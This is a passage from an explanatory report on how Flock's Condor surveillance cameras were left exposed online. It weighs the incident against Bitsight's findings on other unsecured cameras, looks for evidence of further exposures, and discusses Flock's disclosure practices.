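Flock does not appear to have answered the objection directly. In his February post, Castaldo wrote that Bishop Fox has "no incentive to produce favorable results" and that its reputation depends on rigorous work. This is a fair general defense, but he doesn't mention Lin.

Flock should have disclosed the connection, and doing so would not have hurt the company. But the connection is weak evidence that the test was lenient. Security chiefs and investors in security companies often know each other, and Flock's fee gave Bishop Fox a more obvious reason to please its client than an acquaintance between a director and Castaldo. A firm trying to please Flock would also have been unlikely to report nine critical and high-severity issues. The bigger limitation is that Flock wrote the public summary and chose what to leave out.

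### Other cameras on the open internet

The security company Bitsight found more than 40,000 unsecured cameras online worldwide in 2025, according to 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet*. They included cameras in hospitals, offices, shops and homes, and anyone could view most of them with an ordinary web browser. Sixty Condors would add about 0.15% to the count, which Bitsight's researchers think is too low because they didn't try any passwords, not even well-known defaults.

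Some of those cameras showed far more private scenes than any Condor did. A patient in a hospital bed or a baby in a crib has a stronger claim to privacy than a driver at a stoplight. Flock could reasonably point out that its exposure was small by comparison and that its cameras filmed public places.

A Condor in automatic mode zooms in on people and follows them, while a typical shop or baby camera keeps the same view. A camera over a public path also records people who had no part in choosing it. A baby monitor's owner can set a password or unplug it, but a jogger in Brookhaven could do neither, and even the city that paid for the camera relied on Flock to secure it.

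Responsibility was also more concentrated with the Condors, because Flock supplied and ran every exposed one. Its decision about the password affected all of them, and it could close off access to them all within days. Bitsight's researcher João Cruz says there are so many brands and models of exposed cameras that a full count is practically impossible, and nobody could fix all those cameras at once.

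Bitsight's work also makes it more likely that other people had found the Condors. Its researchers saw people sharing and selling access to exposed cameras on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to visit. The researchers don't report seeing any Condors there.

404 Media also describes how Russian agents hacked into webcams at a Ukrainian condo association and a car park in 2024, turned them toward nearby infrastructure and used the footage to plan strikes. A playground camera has little military value, but an exposed camera is more dangerous if a stranger can aim it, so Flock's denial that outsiders could steer the Condors matters.

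### Evidence of other exposures

No clear report of a second Condor exposure had appeared by early December 2026. The closest is DeFlock The USA's *No Password Needed* (2026), published on 30 October, which describes a video of Flock plate readers found online without password protection. This is probably Jordan's video, with the Condors mistaken for plate readers, and nothing in the piece suggests a new discovery.

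No second exposure has been reported, which is some evidence that the problem has not recurred. After December 2025, Flock's critics knew that its cameras could end up on the open internet and had good reason to look for more. They would surely have publicized another open playground feed. Flock also says it can now detect when a carrier moves a camera to another network. But a short exposure could have gone unnoticed, and outsiders would now be less likely to notice a camera on the wrong network because the login would stop them from seeing its video.

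404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that Flock had also accidentally exposed training material for the people who label footage for its software, along with a panel that tracked their work. As in the Condor exposure, and unlike with the plate-reader flaws, outsiders could see something Flock had meant only for its own workers. The cause was probably different, since this case didn't involve Condors or, as far as anyone has reported, a cellular carrier.

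"Isolated" is therefore a fair word for the carrier's mistake, which has happened only once as far as anyone has shown, but not for Flock's habit of trusting that outsiders would not reach its equipment. The new login suggests that Flock no longer relies on that for the Condor. Its security record may also become easier for outsiders to follow, since Flock announces in a headline on *What Makes a Public Safety Platform Secure* that it has been authorized to issue its own CVE numbers since October 2026. That will help only if Flock issues them for embarrassing flaws as well as minor ones.
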